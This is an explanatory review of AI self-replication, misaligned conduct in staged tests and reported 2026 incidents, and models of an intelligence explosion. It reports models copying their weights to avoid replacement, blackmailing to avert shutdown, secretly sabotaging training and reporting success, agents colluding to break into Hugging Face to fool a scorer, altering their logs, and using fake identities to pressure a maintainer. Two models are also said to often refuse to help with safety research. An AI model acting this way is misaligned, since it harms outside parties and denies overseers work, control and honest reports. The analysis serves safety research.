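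Palisade's researchers built a public simulator that projects much faster spread. The website Live in the Future reports that, under the simulator's most favourable conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 would produce 13,000 copies in twelve hours. If it started from one copy, the number would double every 53 minutes. To reverse that growth, defenders would have to clear more than half of the infected machines every hour, which no emergency team could do by hand.

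The figure depends on an unlimited supply of suitable targets. If the same growth continued for 36 hours, there would be about 2.2 trillion copies, more than 250 for every person on Earth. A real worm would run out of machines long before then, and few machines can run a strong model. It would also have to find vulnerable machines and avoid detection. Palisade calls the figure an upper bound, not a forecast. The seven-day spread through Guan and colleagues' network was slower, even though every machine there was vulnerable, and is a better guide to how fast a real worm would spread.

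### Copies that pay for themselves

A model could also rent machines, as any business does. This would let it choose hardware that suits it without having to break in. A cloud company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and causes no complaints.

To survive this way, a copy has to earn more than it costs to run. To multiply, it also has to save enough to set up another copy:

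days to pay for another copy = set-up cost ÷ (daily income − daily running cost)

Suppose a copy rents one chip for $2 an hour, or $48 a day, and setting up another copy costs $300. If it earns $78 a day, it can pay for a second copy after 10 days. If it earns $50, it needs 150 days. If it earns $45, it loses $3 a day and stops when its savings run out. These figures are invented, but they show that a fall in income can greatly slow a model's spread or stop it.

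A bigger model might earn more, but it would also cost more to run. At the same price per chip, a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need 13 chips and cost $624 a day. It would have to earn 13 times as much as the small model to break even.

Competition would probably push income down as well. If an open-weight model can make money from honest freelance work, anyone can rent a machine and have the same model do the same work. Prices should then fall towards the cost of the compute, leaving little for a copy that also has to put effort into hiding. Copies would compete with one another too. Crime is therefore a more likely source of income, since competitors who obey the law stay out of fraud and extortion. But victims complain, which gives cloud companies and the police a reason to look for the copy.

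*RepliBench* found that models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple version of the identity check that banks and payment companies use. The model had to produce a selfie and a matching fake identity card, and some drew a crude card out of geometric shapes. The AI Security Institute expected newer image generators to improve these results substantially, so a failure in 2025 is little reassurance now. A model could also avoid the check by paying one person to open an account or tricking them into it.

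None of the experiments described here required a copy to support itself for months. A worm on hijacked machines needs no income because it pays no rent. Its weak point is that it can be removed, whereas a copy on rented machines can fail if it runs out of money or its account is closed. A model might combine the two approaches by using hijacked machines to earn money and spending it on renting better ones.

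### How much the unguarded test networks matter

Critics of these experiments say the researchers made the targets too easy. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, as saying that Anthropic's test was "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate its headline claim. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

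Kurtzer is right that no small model completed the cycle. Leaving out the break-in also matters, even though other tests have shown that models can break into systems, because the small models failed when they had to combine steps that they could do separately. Each step left out makes it easier to combine the rest.

The planted weaknesses are less of a problem. Guan and colleagues chose them from public lists of flaws that attackers exploit and mistakes that companies commonly make. But every machine had one, which is unrealistic. On a real network, a worm would have to search through many secure machines to find a weak one, which takes time and may attract attention. Still, Kimwolf's two million devices show that the internet has many weak machines, even if they are a small share of the total.

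The absence of defenders is the most serious limitation. Guan and colleagues' network had no antivirus software, active firewall or other intrusion detection, and Palisade didn't use intrusion prevention either. Their experiments therefore measured success rates for entering machines and installing copies, but not how long a copy would last once someone was looking for it. Without that, nobody can calculate whether a worm would spread or die out, however high its success rate. The test worms were conspicuous, though. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out any means of hiding, which a criminal would include.

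The Anthropic researchers suggest some defences, according to Wallstreetcn. Internet providers could watch for television boxes that suddenly send or receive gigabytes of data, and manufacturers could stop shipping devices with weak default passwords, which Britain has banned. Traffic monitoring would help less if the box already streams films all evening or the worm sends the file slowly.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts say that criminals who use AI agents to automate known hacking techniques are a bigger danger than a model that spreads for its own reasons. The experiments fit that view, since the researchers told the models to spread and a criminal could do the same. WannaCry disrupted hospitals within days, so even an AI worm that died out within weeks could do a great deal of harm.

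## What models have done without being told to

The worms built in Toronto and at Anthropic spread because researchers told them to. Staged tests and, since the summer of 2026, real incidents provide evidence on whether a model would copy itself, manipulate people or break into computers without being told to.

### Staged threats of shutdown

In December 2024, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave several models a goal and told them to pursue it at all costs. While working, the models came across documents saying that the developer was about to replace them with a model that had a different goal, and files that appeared to be their own weights. Some models copied the files, which were fake, to another server.

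Anthropic's best-known test, from 2025, gave a model access to a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour.

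In April 2026, researchers reported that seven models had protected another model from shutdown in a staged test. The models may have been applying a human norm about standing up for colleagues, and protecting a different model is not evidence that they wanted to survive themselves. The result still matters to developers who rely on one model to supervise another.

One scenario in Lynch and colleagues' paper is closer to real laboratory work. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent on a fictional Google DeepMind project whose training method would remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent had objected, and the project lead had overruled it. In the clearest run, the agent secretly made the training ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

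Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. One other model interfered secretly once. The remaining ten never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures are a poor guide to how common sabotage is. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, though two of the models often refused to help with it.

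At least one agent has tried to coerce someone outside a test. Lynch and colleagues cite an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad permissions to act on a user's behalf. After a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### What staging and suspicion do to the results

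A staged test puts the model in a situation that might hardly ever arise in practice. The risk in ordinary use depends on two numbers:

harmful acts per task = how often the situation arises × how often the model then acts badly

The test measures how often a model misbehaves in a particular situation, but not how often that situation arises. A model that blackmails someone 96% of the time in a situation that arises once in ten million tasks would do so about once in ten million tasks. A model that misbehaves only 3% of the time, but in a situation that arises once in a thousand tasks, would misbehave about 300 times over the same number of tasks.

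The model may also suspect that it is being tested. In the 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. A developer who saw only the second group would think the model much safer than it was.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the suspicion that the surroundings are simulated, which may lead a model to do things it would not do to real people, from the suspicion that someone is checking its conduct, which may lead it to behave better than usual. The same test can therefore overstate one model's propensity to misbehave and understate another's.

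Researchers usually look for suspicion in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it there. The link between suspicion and behaviour is also unclear in some cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show a link.

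### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

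OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of others there. On 8 July, one agent used the store to post a request for help. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined within hours, and that by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce any flag without breaking into anything. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they assumed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. So hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer. One found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and the agents hoped records of other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the scorer never made the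 check the agents were trying to get around.

In both OpenAI's account and that of Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked a company to pass a test. OpenAI gives a simpler motive, which is that the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues find that less important, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that were active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined quickly. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others acted as recruiters and pressed agents that were almost out of working time to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents'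 chances of passing. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs this way.

The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on a single Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. They also got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, and some altered the records of their own actions to mislead the scorer.

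On 19 July, in a separate run, agents also attacked OpenAI, gaining administrator control of a group of its research machines and obtaining access tokens for the service that stores its passwords and keys.

Neither investigation reports that an agent copied or tried to copy model weights. OpenAI's account mentions weights as something the company secured afterwards. The weights may still have been within reach, since agents with administrator control and access to stored keys had some of what they would need to steal them, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the break-in at OpenAI. The agents had little reason to look for weights, because weights would not have helped them pass.

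*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the software store since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the store. The company shut the store down and made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

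OpenAI then stopped the test, disconnected the research machines from the internet and removed their software store. By 25 July, it had halted all training and use of the internal model behind most of the attack. It has since promised stronger isolation, automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and changes to training.

The changes to training matter most for explaining the behaviour. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, some tasks didn't work as intended, and agents earned rewards for getting around the problem. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and got full marks. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of cheating and probing increased during the training runs that produced the model. In the ExploitGym runs, agents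 were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

Later the same month, an incident occurred at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

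In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages inviting other agents to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

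The agent manipulated a real person without being told to deceive anyone. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so this was not an escape. It also had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

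During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, clearer information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by returning the model to the moment before it submitted the code. They edited its notes on its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The tools were now simulated, so the replays could not harm anyone.

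With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the researchers asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

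Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to carry on. If the model had merely been confused, some of its invalid arguments should have supported the opposite conclusion.

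The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to test eight models in a wider range of situations. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
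| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties. A more skilled model with the same inclination might have gone further. However, more capable models did not try to cheat more often in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, though every model tried sometimes.

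Results at both ends of the table are harder to interpret because some models suspected that the scenario was fake or a test. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would act this way towards real people. The newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their conduct; Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test.

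Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts that Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations, and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic had already disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's September assessment describes what each did:

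- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.

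Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. It found no comparable incidents other than these three and a fourth, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems.

In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they thought everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most replays.

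This kind of reasoning can defeat monitors that read it after the model has acted. In Anthropic's tests, such monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because they too accepted the model's claims that the targets were simulated. Monitors that watch and block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

Anthropic also built its own simulated version of the PyPI exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In the British exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The exercises and their definitions of bad behaviour differed.

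Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic connected its models to the internet by accident, and UK AISI did so on purpose. In his view, nobody was monitoring the tests properly in any of these cases.

### Finishing a task or wanting to survive

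An agent that breaks rules may be trying to finish its assigned task, or it may have surviving or spreading as a goal in itself. Only an agent with the goal of surviving would try to copy itself when copying didn't help with its task.

The real incidents suggest that the models were trying to complete their assigned tasks. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, and some ruined their own runs to help others pass, which would be odd if they valued their own survival. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise in its incidents. UK AISI likewise concluded that Mythos 5 had acted to solve the challenge.

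The staged tests are weaker evidence of a wish to survive than they first appear, because copying themselves was a way for the models Apollo tested to follow their orders. The models had been told to pursue a goal at all costs, and they learned that their replacement would not pursue it.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Much of the evidence is what the models wrote while working, which can be misleading, as it was with Mythos 5. The incidents also weren't a fair test of whether a model would copy itself, because the agents may never have had access to their own weights. A better test would give an agent an easy chance to copy its weights during a task that copying would not help with.

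Even if the agents did all this only to complete their tasks, that isn't very reassuring. An agent will fail at almost any long task if somebody shuts it down halfway, so staying in operation is useful whatever the goal. The agents at Hugging Face set up lasting access to the machines they entered, and the one in Britain left accounts that its successors used. Models can already copy themselves to poorly defended machines when told to, so an agent could do the same if a task gave it a reason.

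The two motives call for different remedies. Developers can reduce rule-breaking in pursuit of a task by removing impossible tasks, no longer rewarding agents that cheat in training, and giving agents a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its exercise, so a working way to give up might have prevented this. A model acting to keep itself running would have no reason to use that option.

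## How AI research could feed on itself

The third ability, speeding up AI development, concerns future models, whereas the incidents of 2026 involved existing ones. If AI does part of the research that improves AI, the improved AI can do more of that research or do it better, which improves AI further. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion relied on this loop. In 2025 and 2026, economists and AI researchers tried to work out when the loop would accelerate progress and when progress would fade.

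The loop could be powerful because the chips that train a model can then run a huge number of copies of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that number for OpenAI. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens each on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. If those 500,000 tokens amount to a day's research, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of people who do research at the leading companies.

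This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until the cost of running them fell.

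### Better software, better chips and more chips

AI progress comes from better software, better chips and more chips. Software here means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training data and scaffolding.

AI could speed up its own development by helping to design faster chips, earning money that pays for more chips, or improving AI software. Manufacturing a new chip design can take years, and companies have to make, install and power any additional chips. Software improvements need none of this, so a company can use a better model for the next round of research almost as soon as it exists.

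Software is already improving quickly. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every six months, the midpoint between eight months for training models and about four for running them. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles only about every two years. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote an estimate that the stock of AI chips has been doubling every seven months, nearly as fast as software has improved. But that growth depends on investment and construction, which millions of automated researchers could not speed up much at short notice.

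Most of the theoretical work is therefore about a *software intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating even though the amount of compute stays the same. In practice, companies would go on buying chips, so some kind of explosion is more likely than these models imply.

### When progress accelerates

Chan and colleagues apply a standard equation from the economics of innovation to AI. Let *A* be the quality of the software, measured for instance by how many copies of a given model a fixed set of chips can run. If AI does all the research, the research workforce grows in proportion to *A*, and

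growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is the return to added research effort. Doubling the workforce multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*λ*, which is less than double if *λ* is below 1, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate that a workforce of fixed size can achieve falls by a factor of 2^*β*.

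Doubling *A* therefore doubles the automated workforce, which raises the growth rate, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers it. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*), so progress accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*.

Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.4. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the whole series takes

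1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + 0.933³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15 units

Even an endless series of doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first doubling. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the total time has no limit. The table shows how long it takes to reach a given improvement if the first doubling takes six months.

| Improvement in *A* | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.4 | *λ* = *β* | *λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.5 |
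|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 5.6 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| 50 doublings (about 10¹⁵-fold) | 7.2 years | 25 years | 216 years |

A small difference between the exponents has a modest effect at first but an enormous one in the end, so it might be hard to tell from the first few doublings which column applies. An explosion in the mathematical sense also need not be sudden. In the first column, improving the software a thousandfold takes more than three years.

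Researchers usually estimate the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Chan and colleagues rely on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The uncertainty is large enough that in two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

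The average of the three estimates gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster within about 17 months, and a year's progress at the current pace would then take five weeks. But a *λ* of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which most models rule out. If *λ* is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is still very fast. Whether *r* is above 1 matters much more than the exact value of *λ*.

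These calculations start from the current pace and leave out the jump in pace that might occur when millions of automated researchers start work. Eth and Davidson guess that this jump could shorten the doubling time from six months to one or two months. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), models the initial speed-up and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. At those limits, *r* has to fall below 1, however high it was before.

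### How long each round takes

In the first column of the table, the fiftieth doubling takes about six days. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so under the equation, improvements eventually come faster than anyone could make them by training new models from scratch.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time*. He finds that the equation can reach infinity on a particular date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, there is no such date, no matter how large each improvement is.

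Progress could be extremely fast even without a mathematical singularity. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations improve the software 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold. After a year, the software is 1,024 times better than at the start. If the improvements keep growing in this way, progress eventually outpaces any exponential curve, though it never becomes infinite. Growth this fast would be enough to overwhelm a company's safety checks.

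Companies could also shorten each round of AI development. More efficient algorithms reduce the time it takes to train a model of a given ability, and developers can train an existing model further instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much time these methods can save.

Ord also objects to calling this an intelligence explosion. When *A* measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers, so he prefers "labour explosion". Because developers could also make the researchers more intelligent, Ord treats the equation as something of a lower bound, and an explosion in intelligence itself still has to be modelled.

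### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Researchers test an idea by training models with it, which takes compute. In a software explosion, the amount of thinking AI systems can do multiplies while the amount of compute stays fixed. If research needs large experiments, millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ* (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and a company responds by using 1.5% more compute per researcher, *σ* is 1.5. If *σ* is 0, the two inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels. If *σ* is above 1, enough research labor can make up for a shortage of compute.

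If *σ* is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on progress. When thinking and compute start with equal weight,

highest possible speed = current speed × 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

This is the speed with an unlimited supply of thinking, however clever the thinkers.

| Elasticity *σ* | Highest speed, as a multiple of the current speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 |
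| 1 or more | No ceiling |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same value applied to AI research, it would limit research to about six times its current speed. Progress would then slow down once the workforce was so large that adding to it hardly helped, because ideas would continue to get harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if *σ* is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. That would mean human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If *σ* is above 1, the usual condition applies, and *λ* must exceed *β*.

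When *σ* is exactly 1, progress has no hard limit, but an explosion still isn't guaranteed because only part of the return to research effort comes from thinking. If thinking accounts for a third of the research input and compute for the rest, a return of 1.2 to 1.9 shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress fades.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One method gave 2.58, which means thinking can readily replace compute. The other gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes 0, the value at which thinking can't replace compute at all.

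The results differ because the two methods measure compute differently. The first counts raw calculations, which became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies used much more compute per employee, as one would expect if compute and people can replace each other. The second method counts how many experiments near the size of its largest training run a company could do with its research compute. The largest runs kept growing, so the cost of each such experiment rose faster than pay did. The companies kept paying for experiments instead of switching to more people, which suggests that people can't replace experiments.

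Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. They had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues quote a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The definitions may differ, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about research compute, one of the most important quantities in the debate.

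### Davidson's case for an explosion

Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, answers the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks estimates from the rest of the economy are a poor guide because they often come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varies by a factor of about two, while in an explosion thinking per chip would grow by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

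Davidson also argues that research is limited by the number of experiments rather than the number of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and that those models keep growing. Davidson answers that training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous ten years, so the number of such experiments fell sharply, but algorithmic progress did not slow.

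He also finds a low ceiling on the speed-up implausible. He thinks an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress at least tenfold and probably more than thirtyfold, though most estimates from the rest of the economy imply a lower limit.

He gives most weight to the argument that AI can improve by several routes, and only one of them has to work. AI researchers could design better experiments, learn more from small models, improve the scaffolding around existing ones, or use models to produce better training data. A shortage of compute prevents an intelligence explosion only if it blocks all of these routes.

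Davidson concludes that *σ* is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute would become a serious limit only late in an explosion. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. A 100,000-fold rise takes about 17 doublings, at an average of three weeks each.

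The best reply is that nobody has observed AI progress with compute held fixed. During the decade Davidson cites, companies' total compute and research staff both grew enormously. Steady progress under those conditions doesn't show what would happen if only the amount of thinking grew. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, note that some software advances depend on scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of compute than with a little. Past software progress may therefore have come partly from growing compute, which would make the estimates of *r* too high.

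More efficient experiments may also help less than Davidson suggests. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make small experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion. If a company uses the gain to train a more capable model, it can still run only as many experiments near that model's level as before. Learning from models a thousand times smaller would allow a thousand times as many experiments, but this gain would come only once. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to learn from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the largest models.

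They might manage it, since researchers already use small models to predict how large ones will perform. The reply removes much of the support Davidson draws from the past decade, but it doesn't refute him. He considers an explosion of this size less likely than not.

### When AI can do only part of the research

The standard equation assumes that AI can already do all of AI research and that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the second assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

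His October 2026 model therefore tracks two quantities. One is the share of research tasks that AI can do, which he calls capability. The other is efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If AI becomes more efficient but can't do a larger share of research tasks, people become the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks, and progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another. People can then concentrate on the remaining 10%, which speeds up research at most tenfold, even if AI does its share instantly and for free. If AI can do a larger share of the tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same compute is spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI work stays the same.

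Tadepalli estimates a return for each quantity by comparing its growth with the growth of research staff. The return has to exceed 1 for each round of progress to sustain the next. He estimates 1.07 for efficiency, which means each doubling of cumulative research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling required. Other published estimates of the return to software research range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

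No public record lists all the tasks in AI research, so he uses METR's *time horizon* to estimate the share that AI can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still required people. After he removes the part of this trend that comes from growing compute, the return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

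Both figures are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, and only the share of tasks did in 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. His finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

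His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it doesn't address the objection that Whitfill and Wu examined. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as only more efficient, and it never reaches full automation. Leaving out compute may make an explosion look more likely than it is, while the other two simplifications could hide ways for one to happen.

### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

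Two papers from September 2026 compare the theory with the state of the industry. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They consider an explosion that compresses years of progress into months a real possibility. They think productivity gains are not yet large enough to start one but are probably getting close.

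Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper isn't independent support for their earlier argument. Despite its warning, the paper describes the evidence on compute as mixed and says there is no direct evidence on how far long training runs would limit progress.

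Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how far away the threshold is. They break the loop into three steps and multiply their strengths:

- how much software improves when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves.

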